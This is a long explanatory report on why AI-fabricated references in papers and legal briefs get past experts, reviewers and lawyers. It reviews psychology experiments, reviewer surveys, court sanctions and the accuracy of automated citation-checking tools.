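These invented terms sound typical of their field, much as a language model's invented titles do. Fradera explains that someone who knows "metabolic", "retrograde" and "complex" may find "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" familiar without having seen them before.

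The researchers also warned 49 participants that a few of the terms were made up, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. Fradera reports that the warning made people more willing to answer "never heard of it", but those who rated themselves highly still overclaimed more than the others, by as much as before. So they were probably not just showing off, because the warning gave anyone who wanted to look clever a reason to spot the fakes.

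In the last study, the researchers changed how knowledgeable people felt by randomly assigning them to an easy quiz about famous US cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz felt they knew more about geography, and then claimed to know more places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. (Some of them may have been thinking of the real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington.) An easy quiz teaches people very little, so confidence alone was evidently enough to increase overclaiming.

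The researchers ranked people by how they rated themselves, so the "experts" Fradera describes as overclaiming most were self-rated. To study actual expertise, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that changed how much participants knew. The more people knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed about it, though the researchers describe the protection as modest.

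Both findings can hold because people can feel expert without being expert. The 2015 finding implies that if two people know equally little about cardiology, the one who is sure of knowing a lot will claim to know more invented heart conditions. The 2024 finding implies that if two people are equally confident but only one is a cardiologist, the cardiologist will claim to know fewer. Real knowledge protected people most when they also rated their knowledge highly, which is when they were otherwise most likely to overclaim.

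Specialists usually have the knowledge to match their confidence when they work in their own field. They may be more likely to miss a fabrication slightly outside it, where they can remain confident while knowing less. Steven Schwartz was in roughly that position in *Mata v. Avianca*, as a state-court lawyer dealing with an aviation treaty.

Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people decided more automatically whether they knew a term, and that deciding this way was associated with fewer mistakes. Less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate, and may have convinced themselves that a term was familiar.

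Expertise probably protects readers better against fabricated technical terms than against fabricated references. An unfamiliar term for a heart condition is a warning to a cardiologist, who knows nearly all the common ones, but an unfamiliar title is normal because no cardiologist knows every paper on the heart. Few specialists will know a cited author's work as well as Chris Rudge knew his colleague's.

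In seven later studies, the same three researchers found that people more often claimed to know invented finance terms, such as "reversed index", when the terms appeared beside "bond", "debt" and "annuity" than when they appeared beside "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". According to OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the work, people who recognise the real terms conclude that they know the subject and so must know the invented terms too.

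Most fabricated references in print also appear among genuine ones, and Zhao and colleagues found that these genuine references tend to name better-known researchers than usual. If the effect carries over from terms to references, a specialist would be most likely to accept a fake in a list full of famous papers.

### False words that specialists knew to be false

Many people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether specialists make such mistakes in their own subject.

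In one experiment, graduate students in biology and history were asked to answer questions from both subjects and watch for errors. Some questions had a false premise, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" The forty-niners were searching for gold, but "California" comes to mind at once, so it is easy to answer without objecting to the word "oil".

Each student was a specialist in one subject and an outsider in the other, so Cantor and Marsh could compare how the same people did in both. The students fell for fewer false premises in their own subject and were less likely to repeat the false information later. But they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh printed the errors in bold and underlined them, so they probably hadn't just skipped over the words. Cantor and Marsh think that people often judge whether a statement is true by a shortcut, such as whether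 it seems to fit, instead of recalling the fact.

This experiment is good evidence that specialists can accept a false detail even when they have the knowledge to reject it. The doctors who missed "basilar ganglia" probably did the same. One limitation is that people answering a quiz question are mainly trying to find the answer, while a peer reviewer or judge has more reason to question the premise. However, these students had clear instructions to look for errors.

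A fabricated reference should be harder to catch than a false premise, because nobody has learned that a particular paper does not exist. The history students, by contrast, had learned that the forty-niners were after gold, which contradicted the question.

### Remembering things that were not there

Some fabricated references may get past experts because they feel they have seen the work before. Memory experiments show that expertise can produce this kind of mistake.

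In *The Dark Side of Expertise* (2007), the psychologist Alan Castel and colleagues gave 40 American undergraduates two lists of 11 words to memorise, with one second for each word. One list named parts of the body. The other named animals that are also the names of professional American football teams, such as dolphins, broncos and ravens. After ten minutes on another task, the students wrote down the words they remembered. They then took a 30-question football quiz, and the researchers split them into the 20 highest and 20 lowest scorers.

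The students who knew more about football remembered more of the animals. But they also wrote down more animals that were not on the list and share their names with football teams (eagles, panthers and cardinals). The difference between the groups accounted for 36% of the variation in correct answers and 14% in these false ones. The two groups did about equally well on the list of body parts, so the football fans' memories were not better or worse in general. Castel and colleagues think that the animals reminded the fans of what they knew about football teams, which helped them remember the list but also led them to add names that were not on it.

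The "experts" were only students who scored in the top half of their group, and there were only three false names to count. More importantly, the eagles, panthers and cardinals are real teams, so the students were wrong only about where they had seen the names.

Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, ran experiments to find out why this happens. They tested fans of professional American football and ice hockey on their memory for team logos from both sports. As in the earlier study, fans were more likely to wrongly say they had seen a logo in the experiment if it belonged to their own sport.

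This could mean that the fans were worse at telling the two kinds of logo apart, or that they said "yes" too readily. Psychologists often separate these possibilities with the formula

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of the logos shown earlier that a person says they saw, and *F* is the share of new logos that the person wrongly says they saw. The function *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a fan says "yes" to 80% of the old logos and 20% of the new ones in the other sport, *d′* is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. If the same fan says "yes" to 90% of the old logos and 34% of the new ones in their own sport, *d′* is 1.28 + 0.41, or 1.69. The fan wrongly recognizes more new logos in their own sport but is about as good at telling old from new.

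Johnson and colleagues used a fuller version of this comparison and found the same pattern. The fans' memory was equally strong for both sports, but they couldn't tell whether a logo felt familiar because they had seen it in the experiment or many times before. When shown game photographs they had not seen before, fans remembered those from their own sport better.

A fabricated reference has something in common with both the logos and the photographs, because its title is new but the researchers' names and the technical terms may be very familiar. The names in the fake credited to Paolone and eight colleagues could therefore mislead an electrical engineer, but one who knows their real paper well may notice the different title. These experiments can't be used to predict which outcome is more common.

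In a survey described in Neuroscience News' *Are You Sure?*, researchers asked people about incidents that never happened, which is closer to fabrication. People who knew more about a subject were almost twice as likely to remember false incidents related to it. The researchers had not yet presented the work at a conference, and a survey can't easily show that knowledge caused the false memories.

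### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have tested reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes. In the best-known test, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers already accepted for publication. Between 418 and 522 reviewers for the *BMJ* read each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they found an average of between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none.

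The reviewers also differed a good deal. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had had the same chance of finding each error, it would have been about 1.4. Some reviewers must have been better or more careful than others, but the figures can't show which.

Several reviewers together catch more errors than one, but some errors still get through. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of noticing an error, and worked independently, all three would miss about a third of the errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports a similar result from an earlier test, in which researchers made up an entire manuscript and 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

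These were methodological errors in reports of medical studies, which reviewers are expected to judge and could find by reading the manuscript. They have to look outside the manuscript to discover a convincing fake reference, so they would probably catch fewer of those, though crude fakes such as "Firstname Lastname" should be much easier to spot.

The counts may also understate what reviewers notice, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the other errors. Planted errors are rare in this research. Of the 22 randomised trials reviewed in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, only two used them. The other 20 used ordinary submissions, where nobody can know how many mistakes there were to find.

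### Trusting citations without opening them

A citation can also make readers trust the sentence before it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this on 303 members of the public recruited online. Each participant typed ten questions of their own choice into a website, got answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant's answers all had either no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

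About half of those who saw citations saw the addresses of the top results of a Google search for the answer. The others saw addresses that the website had picked at random from searches for earlier participants' questions, so those addresses usually had nothing to do with the answer.

The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be reliable. Ding and colleagues also report that random citations raised trust, but their figures give this only weak support. In their statistical model, citations added about 0.39 points to an answer's rating, but this gain was about 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points could well be chance, since the margin of error on each estimate is larger than that.

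The evidence that people seldom checked citations is stronger. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and more than half never did so. Answers with random citations that people had checked got an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from answers without citations. Yet participants who had checked a random citation did not trust the next answers any less.

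People who checked citations also gave lower ratings, but that doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Ding and colleagues think people who already had doubts were more likely to check. If so, people will be less likely to check fabrications that look typical of the field.

A fabricated reference would probably do better in this experiment than a random one because it would be on the right subject. But the participants were asking questions out of curiosity and had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong. Lawyers and reviewers have more reason to check, and the experiment didn't measure how much more often they would.

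### What warnings change

Warnings might help by making people more suspicious in general or by leading them to look things up. The experiments suggest that making people more suspicious is easier, but that it doesn't help much.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 participants who read a misleading article written by AI. A warning beforehand reduced participants' trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's false claims afterwards worked better, but only the warning and correction together removed its influence completely.

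*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* reports that a short lesson on the limits of AI did not make students accept fewer of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, but did make them reject more of the right ones. A reviewer who became similarly skeptical might doubt genuine but obscure references while still accepting fakes with famous names.

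Some warnings get people to check AI output. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and has trouble with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of task. The warning made them significantly more likely to verify the summaries, but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics. Some students had more faith in AI's mathematical ability, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline.

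The result was less encouraging when students had to find sources themselves. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students on a summer course about AI, all of whom already knew that chatbots can be wrong. The students answered questions about current events and collected ten links to support one side of a debate, before and after a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on why chatbots make things up and how to check their answers. After the lesson, they were much more careful with the questions but hardly any more careful with the links, even though the lesson had explicitly covered invented citations. Nineteen students are too few to settle much.

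Incentives help more than warnings, but they don't fully solve the problem. Researchers at the Wharton business school paid participants for correct answers and told them after each answer whether they were right. Scientific American reports that each measure made people less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI, but many still did. Professionals can behave similarly. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat an earlier mistake with a made-up precedent. According to one of the judges, the lawyer then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

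People in most of these studies knew they were dealing with AI. Judges reading briefs and peer reviewers usually don't know whether AI was involved, so they wouldn't know when to apply such a warning. The people who write the documents are in a better position to use it.

### Recognising AI writing is a different skill

Many experiments test whether experts can tell that AI wrote a text. Experts often do badly, but this doesn't show that they would miss fabrications too.

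In *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists read 60 abstracts. Fifteen were the published abstracts of real studies. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote another abstract for every study from the paper's text. The urologists correctly identified 49.3% of the AI-written abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, excluding a few cases where they were unsure. They recognised only 40.0% of Claude's. Urologists who felt confident were right no more often than the others, and the urologists agreed with one another about as often as they would have by chance.

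None of this tests whether the urologists would notice something false. Hack and colleagues told the models to use only the findings in the paper and not to make anything up. The urologists rated the AI-written abstracts as no less credible than the human ones, which was reasonable because all the abstracts described real studies.

A reader who correctly identified every AI-written abstract would still have to look up the references, because AI-written papers can have genuine references and people can copy fake ones into their own papers.

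### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given specialists real and invented references from their own field and asked them which ones exist. Sakai and colleagues argue that it is nearly impossible for people to detect fakes by hand when the references are outside their expertise. That is plausible, but they didn't test it or measure how much better people do inside their own field.

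An experiment that settled the question would need two parts. The first would test what specialists can tell from reading alone. Electrical engineers and psychologists could judge references from both subjects without looking anything up, so that each person would be an expert on half of them, as in Cantor and Marsh's study. Half the references would be real, and these would have to include new and obscure papers, because otherwise people could get most answers right by rejecting anything they hadn't heard of.

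Some of the invented references would be crude, some would have a plausible title and unknown authors, and some would credit well-known researchers with work in their own subject. The experimenters could then calculate *d′* separately for each person's own field and the other one. A higher value for a person's own field would show that expertise helps. If specialists accepted more fakes when they recognised the names, their expertise would also be making them easier to fool.

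The first part would tell participants to expect fakes and so measure what specialists can do when they try, while the second would measure what they normally do. Researchers would ask a journal's reviewers to agree to receive occasional test papers at unannounced times. Each test paper would contain a few fake references, and software would record which links the reviewers opened. Afterwards, the researchers would show the reviewers those references again and ask whether they existed.

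| What reviewers do | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Open no links, and miss crude and convincing fakes equally often | They are not looking at the references |
| Open no links, but object to the crude fakes | They read the list and judge it by appearance |
| Open the link of a convincing fake and accept it | They looked, and the fake fooled them |
| Miss a fake during the review, but reject it when asked directly | They could have noticed it, but were not thinking about it |

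Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. If 30% of reviewers objected to a crude fake and 10% to a convincing one, about 60 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The *BMJ* study had several times as many reviewers for each paper. Some of the fake references would need a working identifier that leads to a real paper on a related subject, as the EFL reference at NeurIPS had. The researchers would also have to keep the test papers off the internet, or Google Scholar might start listing the invented works.

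## What reviewers and lawyers say they check

Nobody has run that experiment, so the best evidence of what readers normally do with references is their own accounts. Two surveys from 2026 asked peer reviewers about this, and lawyers caught citing nonexistent cases have had to explain themselves to judges.

### Skimming the list

Xu and colleagues emailed 300 researchers, picked at random from conference committees and author lists, and also posted a link to their survey on social media. They received 97 responses and discarded three from people who contradicted themselves about how carefully they check references. Thirty of the remaining 94 respondents answered the questions for reviewers.

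Seven of the 30 reviewers said they checked a paper's reference section carefully, 18 skimmed it, and five didn't check it. Xu and colleagues combine the last two groups to report that 76.7% of reviewers don't check thoroughly. Those groups are quite different, because a reviewer who skims could still notice an author called "Firstname Lastname".

When asked what they look for in a reference list, 28 of the 30 reviewers chose missing important work, and only 10 chose whether the cited papers exist. Reviewers find omissions by comparing the list with what they know of the field, and a fabricated title doesn't affect that comparison. Fifteen had rarely or never clicked a DOI to see whether a paper was real.

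Twenty-four reviewers (80%) had never suspected that a submission contained fake references. They may never have looked, or they may have seen few fakes. At the rate Xu and colleagues found in papers published in 2025, a reviewer who had read 50 papers would on average have seen less than one with an invalid reference, though such references may be more common in submissions than in published papers.

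Xu and colleagues' figure of 44.4% taking no action on a suspicious reference is a share of answers, not of respondents. The question was about papers already in print and allowed more than one answer, and 48 of the 108 answers were counted as no action. Forty of those 48 were to verify the reference privately and do nothing more. Respondents were much stricter about a paper containing several incorrect or fake citations, which 56 of the 94 would reject immediately.

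When writing their own papers, 41.5% of respondents had at some point pasted in a reference entry from the internet without checking it, but only 13.8% did so often. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 65 said they always check an AI-suggested reference elsewhere, even if it looks perfect. Two said they keep an AI reference that has a broken link or DOI and delete the DOI, which removes the easiest clue that the reference is fake.

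Nearly everyone (86 of 94) thought authors were mainly responsible for making sure that references are genuine. Only three chose reviewers.

### The citations that reviewers verify

Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers, then surveyed 203 researchers who had reviewing experience and had published at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, or CHI 2026, the leading conference on how people use computers. They focused mainly on the support check, so "verify" in their questions means checking whether a source supports the claim beside it.

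The interviewees verified a few citations and skipped the rest. One estimated that in a paper with a hundred citations, three to five really matter. They tended to open the works that the authors compared their own method with or used to show a gap in earlier research. They were more likely to skip background and related work, especially if the argument around a citation seemed reasonable or matched what they already knew. One said that looking up references was mostly a way to learn something, and another said that 90% of citations can't be verified outside one's own field.

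The survey found the same priorities. Participants rated how important seven types of citation are and how thoroughly they check each type when they don't know the cited work. The table compares each type with background citations, using ratios calculated from Fang and colleagues' statistical model. A ratio of 3.6 means the odds of a reviewer choosing a higher rating on the five-point scale are 3.6 times those for background citations.

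| What the citation is for | Importance | How widely reviewers verify it |
|---|---|---|
| A method the paper uses | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Results to compare with | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Other relevant work | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| A theory or equation the paper uses | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Work the authors criticise | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Other data | 1.6 | No clear difference |

False references can get through even in the types near the top of the table. Park and Cho gave a false reference to "Franz Aichberger, Lily Chen, and John Smith" for a method they compared with their own. This is the second most widely verified type, but NeurIPS still accepted the paper.

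Few participants said they verify almost all citations to unfamiliar work. When asked what makes verification difficult, 87.7% chose lack of time, 63.1% difficulty finding the relevant statement in the source, 47.3% mental effort, 43.3% unfamiliarity with the subject, and 40.4% trouble getting access to the cited papers.

Fang and colleagues asked participants how trustworthy they had found the citations in a paper they recently reviewed, and those who gave higher ratings reported verifying more citations. People who check may learn that most citations are sound, or people who value citations may both check them and think well of them. Neither explanation suggests that general trust makes reviewers skip citations. The survey didn't ask about familiar names or prestigious journals, so it can't show whether reviewers skip a citation because they trust one of these. A reviewer could distrust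 citations in general and still be reassured by one famous name.

Years of reviewing experience made no measurable difference to how much participants said they verified. Experience might make reviewers more alert to false references and so lead them to report checking more, but it might also teach them to check only the ones that look wrong.

Participants could also describe a tool they would like. Seventy-two wanted help finding the passage that supports a claim, and only 15 wanted a check that the cited work exists. The question was about whether citations support claims, which probably steered people away from the more basic check.

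### What the conferences ask for

The six conferences that Fang and colleagues examined ask reviewers to do little of this in their guidelines. Even ICLR, which encourages reviewers to look up citations to help them evaluate the paper, doesn't mention checking whether the references are real. The only citation faults the guidelines mention are omissions, and ICML advises reviewers that some missing references are minor and easily fixed.

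Of the 203 participants, 188 said they consult reviewer guidelines. Half of these had never seen citation verification mentioned in them, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Those who read guidelines more closely and had noticed such advice also reported verifying more. Clearer instructions might help, but conscientious people may just be more likely both to read guidelines closely and to verify citations.

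### The time a full check would take

Reviewers have good reason to say they lack time. If a metadata check takes two to five minutes per reference, a reviewer with five papers of 50 references each would need about 8 to 21 hours, before checking whether the sources support the claims they are cited for. CHI papers averaged more than 80 references in 2024, which would raise the total for five papers to about 13 to 33 hours.

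Fang and colleagues report that AAAI submissions grew from 1,994 in 2015 to 23,680 in 2026. At 50 references per paper, checking every reference in the 2026 submissions once would take 39,000 to 99,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 20 to 50 people.

A spot check of five references takes only 10 to 25 minutes, but it would usually miss a single fake in a list of 50. If three reviewers each checked five at random, the chance that at least one would find it would still be only about 27%. Specialists could save time by skipping the references they recognise, but they might then skip a blended citation because they know the names in it.

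So it makes sense that most respondents think authors should do the checking. An author has to check the reference list only once, while three or more reviewers would each have to repeat the work. But reviewers can't see whether the author has checked it.

### What lawyers told the courts

Lawyers can less easily say that they have too many citations to check. The brief in *Lacey v. State Farm* had 27, and at about a minute each, someone could have confirmed in half an hour that the cases existed.

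404 Media obtained court records for dozens of cases in which lawyers explained or apologised for AI errors. According to *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, the lawyers most often blamed people who worked for them. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free had hired a freelance paralegal to help write the brief. A Hawaii lawyer had paid another lawyer to draft one and said they had worked together before and trusted each other. An Arizona lawyer had relied on a brief writer's experience and earlier work.

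Several of these lawyers had read the drafts. The Florida lawyer read the brief and filed it without reviewing the cases it cited. A New York lawyer, whose husband had recently died, reviewed a clerk's draft but didn't check the citations. They seem to have read for the argument and the writing, as LoDuca did in *Mata*.

Other lawyers trusted a paid product. A lawyer in Washington, D.C., had used Westlaw for 20 years before trying the AI assistant of its competitor, Lexis. He had never had a problem with the assistant, ignored its warning to double-check citations, and filed a brief that cited a nonexistent case. A Louisiana lawyer said she had mistakenly verified her citations with Westlaw's AI-assisted research tool instead of its ordinary database. She is one of the few who claimed to have checked at all, but she admitted she had not verified every citation independently.

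Some lawyers blamed a lack of time. An Indiana lawyer said that a three-day deadline had left him no time to review his paralegal's draft carefully, and a South Carolina lawyer admitted to "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". 404 Media also found lawyers who cited pressure from their firms to work faster and take on more cases.

Checking that a case exists isn't always enough. In *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a federal case in New York, the lead lawyer confirmed on LexisNexis that the cited cases were real and relevant. But the lawyers acknowledged, in a statement in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), that nobody had compared the quotations with the decisions word for word.

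### How far to believe the lawyers

Lawyers facing punishment have a stake in the explanation they give, and admitting carelessness may be the safest thing to say, whatever really happened. Legalytics reviewed 100 recently resolved American cases and found that serious consequences were substantially more common for lawyers who gave misleading explanations or shifted the blame. In 23 cases reviewed by Ars Technica, many judges said the easiest way to reduce a penalty was to admit using AI immediately and be humble, according to beSpacific's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*.

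A couple in New York sued their architect after their house collapsed during building work, and the architect's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in court papers. She denied using AI and said she had copied the material, without verifying it, from another lawyer's brief that she found on Westlaw. The judge openly doubted her account. A different judge had already criticised the brief she said she had copied for citing nonexistent cases. Her supervisor said nothing in his own review had suggested a problem.

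In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, Kevins (2026) found it hard to believe that a lawyer would copy a brief without reading the decision that followed it. She thought it more likely that AI had produced "a very convincing and well-written legal argument" and that the lawyer therefore hadn't taken the time to verify it. The judge was guessing, and the lawyer denied it, but her guess is an example of how a fake's plausibility could itself be the reason nobody checks it.

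The lawyers' accounts also come from a selected group. A lawyer who looks up an invented case normally finds nothing and deletes it, so nearly all the lawyers who end up apologising to a judge didn't look. Their explanations are good evidence of why lawyers skip the check, but not of how often.

### Why not looking is easier to report

The surveys have similar weaknesses. Even if Xu and colleagues' 30 reviewers were a random sample, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be from about 59% to 88%. About 3.5% of the people Fang and colleagues invited completed their survey, and those who care about citations were probably more likely to reply. The researchers also excluded anyone in China, because they couldn't send the US$10 reward there. The interviewees came through personal contacts. Nearly all the participants in both surveys work in computer science, so the results may not apply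 to medicine, where Topaz's team found thousands of fabricated citations.

People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Most of these biases would make checking seem more common than it is, so the finding that reviewers look up few references is probably correct, at least in computer science. It also fits the evidence that most fabricated references in preprints survive journal review.

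Survey answers can support the claim that reviewers don't check references, but they are weak evidence that fake references don't fool experts. Reviewers know when they haven't checked a reference, but those who accept a fake as real don't know they were fooled and so can't report it.

The two explanations also overlap in what the reviewers describe. Eighteen of the 30 skim the reference list, and the interviewees pass over citations that seem reasonable. If such a reader misses a fake citation that looks typical of the field, they have seen it and accepted it on appearance, without examining it closely enough for expertise to make much difference.

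## Which checks catch which fabrications

A reader who judges a reference by its appearance will accept most fakes that look typical of the field, so a reliable check has to compare the reference with something outside the document. The table shows which kinds of fabrication each of seven checks catches.

| Check | Invented outright | Blended citation | Mismatched identifier | Misrepresented source | False technical detail |
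|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the link | Catches it if the link is dead | Catches it if the link is dead | Misses it unless the reader compares the page with the reference | Misses it | No link to click |
| Search for the exact title | Catches it | Catches it if the title is false | Misses it if the title is real | Misses it | Catches invented names of packages or functions |
| Compare every field | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Nothing to compare |
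| Open and read the source | Catches it | May miss false authors | Usually catches it | Catches it | No source to read |
| Ask a model | Unreliable unless the model searches | Unreliable, even with a search | Unreliable, even with a search | Works sometimes, if the model can read the source | Unreliable |
| Ask the author for a copy | Usually catches it | Can reveal which work the author meant | Can reveal which work the author meant | Helps only if someone reads the copy | May produce another invention |
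| Run the code | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Catches false claims about software |

Asking the author is the only check that can identify the real work behind a badly garbled reference, as it did for the "Mineclip" paper at NeurIPS. But it depends on the author's honesty and care. When Judge Castel asked for copies of the cases cited in *Mata*, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written.

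A title search can also find a work that doesn't exist. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his decision. According to UNC Law Library, the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported the full text and turned its citations into links to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

### A working link and a real case

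In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a federal case in Pennsylvania, the plaintiff's lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.*, 2019 WL 1396975, as a Pennsylvania Superior Court decision dated 27 March 2019. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that 2019 WL 1396975 is the Westlaw database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided one day later.

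Someone who checked only that the citation number worked would have found a real decision from the right week. Comparing the parties and the court as well exposes the error in seconds, because neither matches. UNC Law Library reports that both databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation. Lexis is now introducing a system that removes links from suspect citations.

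Comparing fields would not have helped in *Jakes v. Youngblood*. A motion in that case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real 2007 Pennsylvania decision, with the right court, volume and page. The motion claimed the court had emphasised that a plaintiff must show precisely what the defamatory statements were and where they came from. Liu and colleagues found nothing on that point in the decision.

This citation would have passed the link check, the title search and the comparison of fields. Reading the two cited pages might not have settled the matter either, since the lawyer could have given the wrong pages for a real passage. Someone has to read the whole decision to be sure it doesn't contain a point. A false quotation is much quicker to catch, because a reader can search the decision for the exact words.

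### How a program checks two million references

CiteVerifier, the program Xu and colleagues used to audit conference papers, automates the existence check. It splits each reference into authors, title, venue and year. It looks for the title in its store of previously checked references, then in DBLP (a catalogue of computer science publications), Google Scholar and finally the wider web, stopping when it finds a match. If nothing matches, a language model splits the reference again in case the first attempt went wrong, and the search repeats.

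The program scores how closely the title in the reference matches each title it finds, based on how many single characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. In the simplest version of this measure, eight changes in an 80-character title give a score of 0.9. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 because only 0.4% of references in real papers scored that or less, mostly through scanning errors, hyphens and typing mistakes. Of the references generated by language models, 50.3% scored 0.9 or less.

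People then checked the references below the threshold. One of them, "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", gave the right authors and conference for a real paper, but that paper's title is much longer and spells out both abbreviations. A person could still find the paper. But a NeurIPS 2025 paper cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which nobody could find.

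A third reference, to a 2018 article on using heat maps to detect malicious circuits in computer chips, was harder to judge. Google Scholar lists the article only because other papers cite it, and its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suspect that such entries may refer to internal or restricted papers, but they counted this one as untraceable. Even a careful search by hand can leave doubt about whether a work exists.

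Only 739 (29%) of the 2,530 references that reached this stage proved invalid, but the program had cut the number people needed to check to about one in 870.

### Thirty fakes in ten thousand references

Most of the flags were false alarms because fabricated references are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimated that in 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 0.39% on arXiv were fabricated. If 30 of 10,000 references are fabricated, a program that wrongly flags 0.4% of genuine references will raise about 40 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 30 fabrications, only 30 of its roughly 70 flags, or 43%, will be right.

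In general, the share of flags that are right is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *r* the share of fabrications the program catches and *f* the share of genuine references it wrongly flags. With the same program and Zhao and colleagues' rate for SSRN, 1.91%, about 83% of the flags would be right. To be right 90% of the time when 0.3% of references are fake, a program that missed nothing could wrongly flag only about three genuine references in 10,000.

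CiteVerifier wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the genuine references in the audit, partly because Xu and colleagues had already filtered out badly extracted text. But invalid references made up only 0.03% of the total, so most flags were wrong.

Such a program is still worth using despite a low figure of this kind. At two to five minutes each, someone could check 70 flagged references in two to six hours, while checking all 10,000 would take 330 to 830 hours. But it is risky to treat a flag as proof that a reference is fake, because with 50 references per paper and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 18% of papers without any fakes would have at least one flagged reference. At a conference the size of AAAI 2026, which had 23,680 submissions, that could be more than 4,000 papers.

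### Five tools on the same references

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five open tools on 104 references from three documents. Its researchers had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including false titles, wrong authors and DOIs that did not resolve.

| Tool | Problem references found, of 33 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
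|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef's flags were no more accurate than flagging all 104 references, which would have been right 32% of the time. HalRef is designed for papers in ACL conference format or a ready-made reference file, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The study attributes this result to errors in extracting references from PDF files, gaps in the databases and limits on how often a program may search them.

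These false alarm rates, from 28% to 75%, are many times higher than CiteVerifier's. Even HalluCiteChecker, which had the lowest rate, would flag about 2,800 genuine references in 10,000 while catching 16 of the 30 fakes.

The tools probably do better than that on ordinary papers. If RefChecker wrongly rejected half of all genuine references, Russinovich and colleagues would have found far more affected papers than one in 20 in their audit. The researchers who ran the comparison used only three documents, chosen because they contained problem references, and may have counted minor warnings as flags.

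### Checking while the model writes

Some systems check references before a reader sees them. Rao and colleagues turned their test of web addresses into a short program that three models could call while answering questions, so they could replace bad addresses. The share of addresses that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

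The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because the sites blocked automated visits. In a sample of 600 of these, about 89% were live or blocked but accessible. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

A program that checks whether a link opens has the same weakness as clicking the link, because it doesn't compare the page with the claim. A model that tries addresses until one opens may cite a real page about something else.

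Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit go further by retrieving papers from an index and using ordinary code to verify each citation. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent one. The remaining problems, which a title search wouldn't catch, were small errors copied from the index and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

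### Asking a model to check

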